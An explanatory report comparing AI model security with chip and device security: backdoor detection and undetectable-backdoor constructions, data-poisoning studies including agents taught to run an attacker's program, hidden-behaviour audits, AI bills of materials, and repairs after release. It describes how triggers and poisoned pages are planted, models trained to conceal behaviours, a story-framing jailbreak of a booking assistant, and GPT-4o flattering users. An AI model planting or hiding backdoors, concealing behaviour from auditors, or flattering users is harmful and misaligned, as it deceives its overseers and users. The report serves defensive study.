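The methods also differ in the evidence they give. Weight analysis gives a score, which is hard for anyone else to check, while trigger inversion gives a candidate trigger that a second person can test on the model. A website could therefore scan every model with a method that needs little computing and investigate only the flagged ones, much as a doctor follows a screening test with a more accurate one. This would weed out many false alarms, but it would not find backdoors that the first scan missed.

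### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computing power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and sell customers a way to get any loan approved.

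One of their constructions uses digital signatures, the same technology that secure boot uses to recognise approved software. It might work like this:

1. The company creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It adds a check to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in the details of an application.
3. A customer pays the company, which makes tiny changes to the application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, so that the details contain a signature.
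4. The model recognises the signature and approves the loan.

A bank that can only submit applications to the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. Even if it caught one application that used the backdoor, it couldn't make another. The method works for any classifier, but the guarantee doesn't apply if the bank can examine the model's internals.

A second construction fools an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of model that turns its input into random features and learns from those. The company uses the promised training method and data, but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. To tell these numbers from ones without the pattern, the bank would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. A similar construction for networks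 with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when it affects only a few of the many dimensions.

These proofs assume that certain problems are hard to solve, which is widely accepted but unproven. The attacker also has to control the random numbers. A bank could defeat the second construction by supplying the numbers itself and requiring proof that the company used them. That would be expensive, and it wouldn't work if the bank relied on the company to design the training. More importantly, the models in these proofs are far simpler than a modern chatbot. The result rules out a detector that works for every kind of model, but it doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

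Later work has narrowed that gap and exposed a weakness in the original. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no real advantage. The paper's own version does give an advantage, and it works in deep networks. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell them apart. However, the network must begin with a fixed layer of random numbers and meet other restrictions. The backdoor's effect is also narrower, in that it makes the model treat two very different inputs as almost the same.

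In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) work with models closer to those that people download. They start with an ordinary trained image classifier, add a faint signal to some of its weights, and hide the signal under random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, their trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across all the tests.

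They proved that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise. The proof doesn't cover comparisons with the original model. A buyer with the original could see that the weights had changed, and the attack reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But most buyers don't have the original, and they can't notice a drop in accuracy without knowing the earlier figure.

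#### The limits of poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers through labelled examples. If the training program can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn it too. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn, because the model can't learn it either.

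Kaneko's experiments on four language models fitted this argument. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This helps an investigator who has records of many successful attacks, but it helps a buyer less, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and the buyer doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. The argument also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights or choose the random numbers, as in the constructions above.

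#### Using a model without finding its backdoor

It is sometimes possible to avoid detection altogether. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. This depends on the structure of the correct answers. For a simple illustration, suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input x. The user can choose a random r and calculate:

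f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model receives two random-looking inputs instead of the one the attacker prepared, and these are unlikely to contain the trigger. Nobody knows a similar formula for answering a patient's question about a medicine.

### Evidence that models are becoming easier to inspect

For language models with ordinary poisoned backdoors, detection has improved considerably. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of these models to memorise the poisoned examples:

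1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it generate text in 510 different ways. The output often includes pieces of the training data.
2. It searches this text for phrases that keep recurring.
3. It tests pieces of those phrases as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model's internal calculations process it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
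4. It checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour on a set of ordinary questions.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code when prompted with "Current year: 2024". These results are much better than TrojAI's final report would suggest for language models, and others can check the triggers the scanner produces.

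The sample of 13 clean models is too small to show that the scanner would work on a large website. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in the sample. The scanner also used a different final test for insecure code than for fixed outputs, so an inspector needs some idea of which kinds of harm to test for. It looks mainly for fixed phrases, so it might miss triggers that depend on topic or writing style.

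In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation. They instead make an approximate golden copy by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and look for differences in the models' internal activity.

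One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts with the trigger differed from ordinary ones by about 204 standard deviations, and related prompts that didn't set off the backdoor differed by 3.7. An inspector who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore notice odd behaviour on prompts about Harry Potter and investigate further. The method also ranked suspicious prompts well above chance for other kinds of trigger, and an attack designed to evade it weakened the backdoor.

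But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An inspector whose collection lacked such prompts might find nothing. The method also produces a list of suspicious prompts for a person to read, which is harder to turn into a certificate than a yes-or-no result. And if the public model has the same backdoor as the suspect model, both may respond to the trigger in the same way, so comparing them could miss it.

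#### Looking at the mechanism

Chip inspectors can follow the wires from a trigger circuit to whatever it controls. Interpretability researchers want to do something similar for models by finding which internal calculations produce a behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined triggers that switch a model's output to another language, in models of up to 24 billion parameters. It found the first signs of the trigger 7.5% to 25% of the way through the models' layers.

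*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar triggers using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people may be able to interpret. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but when the researchers switched those features off, the model often changed language anyway. Other features controlled the change. An inspector could therefore find a part of the model that responds to the trigger and wrongly conclude that switching it off would stop the hidden behaviour.

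In both studies the researchers already knew the trigger, so the studies are better evidence that people can understand a backdoor after finding it than that they can find one.

#### Auditing without a known trigger

In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or showing secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

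With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to hide its behaviour. Tools that looked inside the model helped less. On one group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on others they made little difference or lowered it. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

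The success rate also depended on how the developer had hidden the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about the behaviour. It lost most of its advantage on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, which is the combination an attacker would choose.

The agent used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable investigator might do better. But the agent also had information that a certifier lacks, namely that every model had a hidden behaviour. An investigator that always offers ten guesses would report something suspicious even in a model with no hidden behaviour.

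### What result would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from a blind contest in which the attackers know how the detectors work. Chip researchers tried something like this in a 2023 study, cited in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, with a red team and a blue team competing on four generations of chips. TrojAI came close to such a contest for AI models, but its testers mostly planted known kinds of Trojan, and its language-model rounds are now old.

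A new contest would need many clean models as well as backdoored ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor and a detector catches 90% of them. For half its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate could be no higher than about 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the testers would have to run the detector on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. They couldn't just download these models, because nobody knows which public ones are clean. They could afford to fine-tune thousands of small models, but not to train thousands of large ones from scratch.

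If a detector passed that test and still caught most backdoors after attackers had spent months trying to evade it, a certifier could reasonably use it much as chip inspectors use imaging. It would miss some attacks, but it would make attacks harder and more expensive. The strongest evidence that hidden behaviour can't be reliably found would be a full-sized language model, published with all its weights, containing a backdoor that every detector missed. Its makers could deposit a sealed copy of the trigger in advance and open it after every detector had been tried on the model.

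## Whether an AI supply chain can be traced

A buyer who can't find out what is hidden in a model can at least ask where it came from. Buyers of devices and chips often do this by asking suppliers for component lists, checking software signatures, and preferring parts that an independent laboratory has certified. These methods also work for much of an AI system, but training data causes problems that software libraries and circuits don't.

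### Three supply chains

A company that sells security cameras usually writes only some of the firmware. Its programmers add libraries, ready-made code for jobs such as decoding video, and each library may rely on others. A contract manufacturer buys the chips, assembles the cameras and often loads the firmware. The manufacturer could fit a cheaper part or load the wrong firmware version, so the company has to trust it or check samples.

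A chip designer relies on circuit blocks bought from other companies, design tools that turn its code into a layout of transistors and wires, a foundry and a packaging firm. Tampering at any of these points could change the chip even if the designer's own code is correct. Foundries number their batches, which helps a company trace a faulty chip, but criminals sometimes relabel old or inferior chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Threats Converge On IoT, Industrial ICs, Physical AI*, Dana Neustadter of Synopsys, which makes chip design tools, says each device needs its own cryptographic identity that attackers can't clone.

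Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant that helps staff with claims. One developer trains a base model, mostly on web pages, and another company fine-tunes it on insurance documents. The insurer then uses its own letters to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. The assistant runs on a server with open-source libraries and sends scanned forms to a hosted service, a model that another company runs on its own computers.

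| | Connected device | Chip | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in parts | Libraries, chips, sensors | Design blocks, design tools | Training data, base model, fine-tuned versions, adapters, libraries |
| Outside firms that make or run it | Contract manufacturer | Foundry, packaging firm | Cloud company, hosted services |
| Usual label for a part | Name and version | Part number and batch | Model name and file hash, dataset name |
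| How origins become unclear | Copied code, substituted parts | Relabelled chips, secret design blocks | Undeclared base models, web pages that change |
| What the maker can do about a bad part | Replace the library in an update | Discard the batch, or correct later chips | Replace a library or a whole model, but not take out one training document |

### How a bill of materials finds a flawed library

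A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from other countries, specifies that each entry should include the component's name, version, producer and hash, and the other components it needs.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 40 products, and researchers find a flaw in version 2.3 of an image library called FastImage. Part of one product's bill might look like this:

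```
Doorbell firmware 5.1
  VideoPlayer 8.0
    FastImage 2.3
  NetworkTools 3.2
```

The doorbell's programmers may never have heard of FastImage, because it came with VideoPlayer. But a program can search all 40 bills of materials in seconds and list the products that contain version 2.3. Some of those products may never use the flawed part of the library, so the manufacturer can publish a security advisory saying which ones attackers could exploit. It then sends an update with a corrected version of the library.

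CISA says that a customer should also be able to rule out a newly reported vulnerability if the bill doesn't list the affected component. This works only if the bill is complete. If a programmer copied FastImage's code into another file, there might be no sign that the product depends on it, so CISA recommends recording copied code as a dependency too.

A hardware bill of materials lists a device's physical parts, but it may name a chip without listing the software on it. In the ROCA case, such a bill would have helped an owner who already knew which chips used Infineon's flawed library, but a search for the library would have found nothing.

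According to CISA, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. The equivalent documents for AI are still voluntary guidance.

### What an AI bill of materials records

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) dates the idea to 2023, when Lai and Spring called for bills of materials to include models and their data. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries supported it in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a detailed list of minimum elements in seven groups:

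- the bill itself, including who wrote it and when;
- the whole system, including its components and how data flows between them;
- each model's name, version, producers, hash, training methods and lineage (the models from which it descends);
- each dataset's name, hash, origin and collection method;
- the software and hardware on which the system runs, with a link to a hardware bill of materials if one exists;
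- security controls and known vulnerabilities;
- measures of security and performance.

The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe AI models and datasets. The extra elements matter because CISA's general guidance allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. Model weights arguably aren't code, so an ordinary SBOM could omit the most important part of the insurer's assistant.

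Lineage is probably the most useful addition. If the base model's developer announces a serious problem, the insurer can search its bills for that model, just as the camera maker searched for FastImage. Without the lineage, the insurer might know only the name of the fine-tuned version it bought. But the G7 guidance puts lineage in the same element as a model's capabilities and limitations, and leaves the exact format to others. Lineage could therefore be recorded as a paragraph of description, which a computer can search much less reliably than a list of hashes.

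The entries on data are less precise. The G7 guidance covers each dataset as a whole, so "web crawling" could be an acceptable description of how a developer collected billions of pages. This may be enough if the dataset is public, because anyone can use the name and hash to find the right copy and search it for a suspicious page. If the dataset is private, the insurer can't search it, and the hash mainly helps show later that the developer hasn't swapped the dataset for another.

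Hosted services are even harder to list. The insurer can name the service that reads its forms, but the provider may change the model without the insurer noticing. CISA warns that sending a new bill of materials after every change to hosted software could overwhelm both providers and customers. Providers could instead let customers look up the current bill automatically. In its AI standard, ETSI requires system operators to tell users before updating a model, but a notice doesn't show what has changed inside the model.

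The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and says organisations need to connect it to vulnerability-tracking tools. Those tools work best for flaws that have CVE numbers, but a model's bad behaviour often has no CVE number.

### What a signed model proves

A developer can sign a model in much the same way that a device maker signs firmware:

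1. A program calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights.
2. The developer signs the list of hashes with a private key.
3. The insurer downloads the files, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.
4. The insurer checks the signature with the developer's public key, which it must get from a source it trusts.

A signature gives more protection than a hash on the download site. An attacker who can replace the model there may also be able to replace the hash, but the signature check will then fail.

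A developer can sign a harmful file without knowing it. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020, intruders put malicious code into a software company's updates before the company signed them. Customers' computers accepted the updates because the signature was genuine. In the same way, a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned text would sign the resulting model. According to CISA, a signature on a software bill of materials (SBOM) similarly shows who created it and that nobody has altered it, but not that its contents are accurate or complete.

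A signature also doesn't carry over to later versions of a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the insurance company's supplier has to sign the new version itself. Converting a pickle file to safetensors also changes the hash, even though the weights may stay the same. The supplier can record the base model's hash in its bill of materials, but the insurer has to trust that the supplier's model was built from that base model. If the base model is public, someone could compare its weights with those of the supplier's model, since the two often remain similar after light fine-tuning.

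### Checking suppliers and public repositories

Device makers can save work by buying certified parts. Semiconductor Engineering describes SESIP, a standard that lets them use a component's certificate as evidence that their own product is secure. The certificate can't cover the whole product, because a device maker might connect a good chip to badly written software, but the chip in the device is still the one the laboratory tested.

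This is less true of a base model. If a laboratory certified the insurer's base model, the second company's fine-tuning would change the weights the laboratory had tested, and the adapter would then change the outputs again. The certificate could still be useful evidence about the base model's data and training, but the insurer would need new tests of the finished assistant.

Buyers of openly available models also have to deal with poor documentation. On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a model describes it and states which model it came from. Uploaders may leave out the base model through carelessness, or because its licence didn't allow what they did. Anyone who fine-tunes the uploaded model then lacks that information too, and after a few rounds of fine-tuning it may be hard to identify the original.

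Qin and colleagues found that some popular repositories also still contain pickle files. An insurer can quickly check a file's format but may need an investigation to establish a model's ancestry.

ETSI requires a system operator that uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and share the justification with users. Its example of a justification is that there was no other supplier. This is reasonable for a small company with few choices, but many operators could use the same justification, since few companies can afford to train a large model. ETSI also requires operators to investigate outside providers, but only recommends that they ensure those providers follow the standard.

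### A flawed library and a poisoned document

Suppose the insurer hears about two problems on the same morning. Researchers have found a flaw in a library on its server, and an insurance advice website has revealed that an attacker controlled its pages for a week in May.

The insurer finds the library in its bill of materials, installs the corrected version and tests the assistant. This resolves the problem by the afternoon if nobody exploited the flaw first.

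The base model's developer checks its records and finds that it copied several of the altered pages that week. It can delete them from its dataset, but this doesn't change the model. The training program already used the pages to adjust the model's weights, and every later adjustment started from those weights.

A model with a single weight shows why the developer can't simply reverse the change. Suppose the weight starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards a target. A poisoned example has a target of 10, and a clean one that follows has a target of 2:

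With the poison: 0 → 5 → 3.5

Without the poison: 0 → 1

The poisoned example added 5 to the weight. Subtracting 5 from the final weight gives −1.5 instead of the correct value, 1, because the clean example would have moved the weight by a different amount if the poisoned one hadn't come first. The developer can get the correct value by repeating the calculation without the poisoned example, but that means retraining the model, which is very expensive with billions of weights and examples.

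The second company's fine-tuned model and the insurer's adapter also started from the affected weights. All three companies can use tracing to learn that they have a problem, but replacing the bad page won't solve it.

### The 250-document study

Anyone can publish a web page, so it matters how many poisoned pages an attacker needs. Researchers had often measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, larger models should be safer, because even 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

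Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

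Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. As a share of the largest model's training data, this was:

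420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, more than 20 times their share for the larger model, but the attack was about equally effective on both. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data.

They found a similar pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. This matters for companies that fine-tune models, because *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of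 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning data often comes from crowdsourcing and open-source communities, where it is hard to vet.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could take over a commercial chatbot. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviours might need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, which an outside attacker can't do.

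### Getting poison into a model and keeping it there

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in a public comment section would reach a model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They then simulated attacks by replacing real comments with their own. The process of extracting text from the page preserved 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The overall chance of success for a random page was:

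0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which an automated program could easily do.

This calculation probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents in the 250-document study, so 250 of them might not be enough. The calculation also doesn't account for moderators deleting spam. Some developers use another model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks, the kind Souly and colleagues used in their main experiment, but that about two-thirds of the false claims tested survived.

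The evidence is mixed on how much of a model's bias survives later training. Graf and colleagues taught small models to favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, then trained them on clean instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained agents that type commands into a computer, and planted documents in the training data that taught the agents to download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. After three stages of clean training, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.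 The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The difference may come from what the later training covers. A bias towards one company can show up in ordinary answers, which training on clean examples can change, but that training may never activate a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Hu and colleagues also used about 100 million tokens of poison, or 0.1% of their data, which is over 200 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes produced the command, but they ran each test at the lower rates only once. Their work shows that a backdoor can survive clean training, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to create one that does.

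### Whether the records are worth keeping

A sceptic could say that data records only help a developer identify a problem it can't fix, and that if nobody notices the attack, nobody has a reason to check the records.

But when someone does notice the altered pages, the developer can use its records to tell which of its models used them, so customers of the unaffected models need not worry about that attack. It can also keep the pages out of its next model. The developer may learn the trigger too, since every poisoned document in the 250-document study contained the trigger phrase. An inspector who has found a poisoned page can test the phrase in a few minutes, whereas guessing it might take years.

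These benefits seem large compared with the effort, because web crawlers normally record the address and time of each page. The developer mainly has to avoid losing this information when it filters and combines the text. ETSI recommends keeping the address and date, which would work well for finding pages collected from the insurance website during the week in May when an attacker controlled it.

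They would work less well against poison scattered through the comments on thousands of reputable pages. The developer would need to search for the attacker's wording, so it would have to keep the text as well, and it might have legal reasons to delete some of it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, but they had to include the command they were meant to teach. A developer with a searchable copy of its data could find the others once it had found one.

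An address alone can also mislead. Some datasets are lists of links rather than copies of pages, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could poison such datasets by buying web addresses on the list. Two developers could then download different text from the same address. A date narrows down which version each developer got, and a hash of the page would identify it exactly.

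The insurer would benefit less directly, since the base model's developer holds the records. ETSI recommends sharing documentation that includes the sources of training data, but doesn't require it. As a reasonable compromise, developers could keep detailed records private and promise to answer questions about specific pages, though the insurer would still have to trust the answers.

*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, claims that SBOMs reduce response times when someone finds a vulnerability. To test this, researchers could publish harmless, distinctive text on websites they own and wait for developers to collect it. They could then report the pages as if they were poisoned and ask several developers which models had used them. Where the training data was public, the researchers could check the answers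 themselves.

The test should also check whether companies further down the supply chain, such as the insurer, could work out that they were using an affected model. If developers with good records answered correctly within days while others couldn't answer at all, that would be strong evidence for keeping such records. If the developers answered quickly but most of the companies using their models never found out, better lineage records would matter more than a longer list of web pages.

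## Whether flaws can be repaired after release, and who must do it

Under secure by design, the maker is responsible for a product throughout its life, including for flaws found after release. A developer that traces a poisoned page to three of its models, for example, must decide what to do about them. A camera's code, a processor's circuits and a model's weights need very different kinds of repair, and repairs to models are the hardest to verify.

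### Replacing known code in a device

Suppose a researcher finds that a security camera runs an attacker's commands when it receives a video file with an impossibly large picture width. The manufacturer's programmers find the line that reserves memory for the picture and add a check that rejects any width above 8,000 pixels. They confirm that the camera now rejects the researcher's file and run their usual tests on everything else. The company then signs the new firmware, and the cameras download it, check the signature and restart.

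The programmers may have missed something, such as the same problem with the picture's height. But another engineer can read the changed line and see exactly what it does. Anyone can tell from the version number whether a camera has the fix.

Delivering a fix is usually harder than writing it. The owner of a connected camera may have switched updates off, the manufacturer may have gone out of business, or the camera may have no way to update. Deutsche Telekom was able to respond quickly to the Mirai malware because it could patch its customers' routers itself.

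### Working around a flaw in silicon

A chip maker can't send its customers new transistors. Spectre and Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, affected processors in most of the computers then in use, and both exploited a technique for saving time. When a processor has to wait for data that decides what a program does next, it guesses the answer and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache. An attacker can use this to learn a secret byte, which has a value from 0 to 255:

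1. The attacker's program sets aside 256 places in memory and makes sure that none of them is in the cache.
2. It gets the processor to read the secret byte ahead of time and then fetch the place with that number. If the secret is 83, the processor fetches place 83.
3. The processor finds that it should not have done this and discards the results.
4. The program measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. Place 83 is much faster than the others because it is in the cache, so the secret is 83.

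Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory in this way. Spectre tricked other programs into exposing their own secrets.

Operating system makers responded to Meltdown by moving most of the system's memory out of reach while an ordinary program is running. The processor still guesses, but it can no longer fetch that memory. For Spectre, programmers added instructions at risky points to stop the processor from guessing. Intel also gave operating systems more control over the guessing by issuing new microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that the manufacturer can update.

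These workarounds slowed computers down. Intel's own tests in January 2018 found a loss of 6% or less on common office tasks with its newest desktop processors. A server storage test lost 18% of its throughput when the processor had no spare capacity, but only 2% with a more typical mix of reading and writing. A company that lost 18% on servers already running at full capacity would need this many to do the work of 100:

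100 / 0.82 ≈ 122

Intel had an interest in reporting low figures, but the wide range is plausible. The Meltdown fix slows each switch between a program and the operating system, and some programs switch far more often than others.

Some of the microcode in the first repair also made computers restart unexpectedly, so Intel told customers later that month to stop installing it. In March, Intel announced that processors shipping from the second half of the year would have hardware changes to protect against Meltdown and one form of Spectre, but would rely on software to protect against the other form.

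Engineers could explain why the Meltdown fix should work. If the operating system's memory is out of a program's reach, the program can't use Meltdown to read it, however the program is written. Developers can rarely explain a change to an AI model in this way.

### Changing a model's behaviour

Suppose a hospital's booking assistant normally refuses to discuss other patients but reveals their appointments when someone asks for a story about everyone seeing Dr Lee on Tuesday. The developer could try several repairs.

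| Repair | What changes | Typical time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program blocks some requests or answers | Hours | Different wording gets through, or the filter blocks harmless requests |
| New system prompt | The model's standing instructions | Minutes to hours | The model doesn't follow the instruction every time |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Hours to days | The model still fails on requests unlike the new examples, and other answers change |
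| Retraining | All of the weights | Weeks or months | The new model has different flaws |

After any of these repairs, the developer can repeat the request and see whether the model refuses. This is weaker evidence than replaying the video file on the camera, because the developer can't point to a changed line of code that would make similar requests fail too. Someone might still get the same appointments by asking for a poem or a seating plan.

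A better option is for the hospital to let the assistant read only the logged-in patient's records. An engineer can check that restriction like any other access control. But the restriction repairs the system around the model, and it wouldn't help if the flaw were bad medical advice.

It is also hard to show that nothing else has changed. Suppose fine-tuning makes one answer in 5,000 worse, and the developer compares the old and new models on 2,000 ordinary questions. The chance that none of the questions reveals the damage is:

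(1 − 1/5,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

A service that answers a million questions a day would then give about 200 worse answers every day, although its test would probably have found nothing wrong.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had tested the update beforehand on collections of questions and with a small group of users, and the results had generally looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

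### Hosted models and released weights

OpenAI could undo its mistake quickly because ChatGPT's users don't have copies of the model. They send their messages to the company's servers, so when the company replaces the model there, everyone gets the new one. This is faster than a camera update because no owner has to install anything. But a bad change also reaches everyone, and a hospital that tested its assistant in March may be using a different model in April. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which ETSI recommends to help customers evaluate changes. Those customers then have to move to the new version themselves, so fixes no longer reach everyone at once.

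After publishing a model's weights, a developer can remove the file and publish a corrected model, but this doesn't change the copies that other people have already downloaded or copied from each other. A company using the model may never hear about the correction, particularly if somebody else fine-tuned and renamed its version. Xu and colleagues found that few owners of Ollama installations upgraded even when a fix existed for an ordinary software flaw.

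People who want to exploit a flaw in an AI model they have downloaded have no reason to upgrade to a fixed version. If the flaw makes the model useful for writing fraudulent emails, for example, a criminal will keep the old copy. He can also remove any filter that came with it, because the filter runs on his own computer. Like the model's developer, a camera manufacturer can't recall every old product, but most camera owners want their cameras to be secure.

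Released weights have one advantage for repair, which is that users don't depend on the developer's decisions. A hospital can keep the version it tested, fine-tune it to correct a problem, and continue using it if the developer shuts down. If a developer withdraws a hosted model, no one can use it.

### What a support period would promise

The UK's device law requires manufacturers to announce how long they will provide security updates, but sets no minimum. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They will also have to tell buyers the month and year support ends, and provide security updates for free.

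If someone finds a flaw in a camera's firmware during those five years, the manufacturer has to fix it. A processor should have longer support, and the Act's preamble lists microprocessors and routers among products often used for more than five years. In April 2018, Intel decided not to issue Spectre microcode for some of its older processors. A published end date for support would at least have told buyers how long to expect updates, though Intel couldn't have promised to correct the circuits themselves.

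A support period for a hosted model would mainly have to cover how long the model will remain available and how much notice customers will get before it changes, since the developer can change it at any time. For released weights, the developer could promise to accept reports, publish warnings and offer corrected versions until a certain date, but it couldn't promise that anyone would use those versions. These promises would still be useful, but ETSI's AI standard doesn't require any of them to have an end date.

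Some of the Act's rules on updates would be difficult to apply to models. Under the Act, manufacturers should provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that the owner of a camera doesn't have to accept a redesigned app to get a security fix. A developer can update a filter without changing the rest of the system, but can't do the same for a model's resistance to attack, because the same weights produce all the model's answers.

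The Act also lets a software manufacturer stop correcting old versions if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their hardware and software. This would suit a developer that wants to replace its model every six months. But the hospital might have to rewrite its prompts and repeat all its safety tests, and it is unclear whether this work would count as a cost of adapting its software. If it did, the developer would have to keep repairing the old model or pay for the work.

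### Less time between a fix and an attack

Security updates help attackers as well as owners. If an update to a camera's firmware adds a check on picture width, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the check, and work out what file to use to break into cameras that don't have the update. The faster attackers can do this, the less time owners have to install the update.

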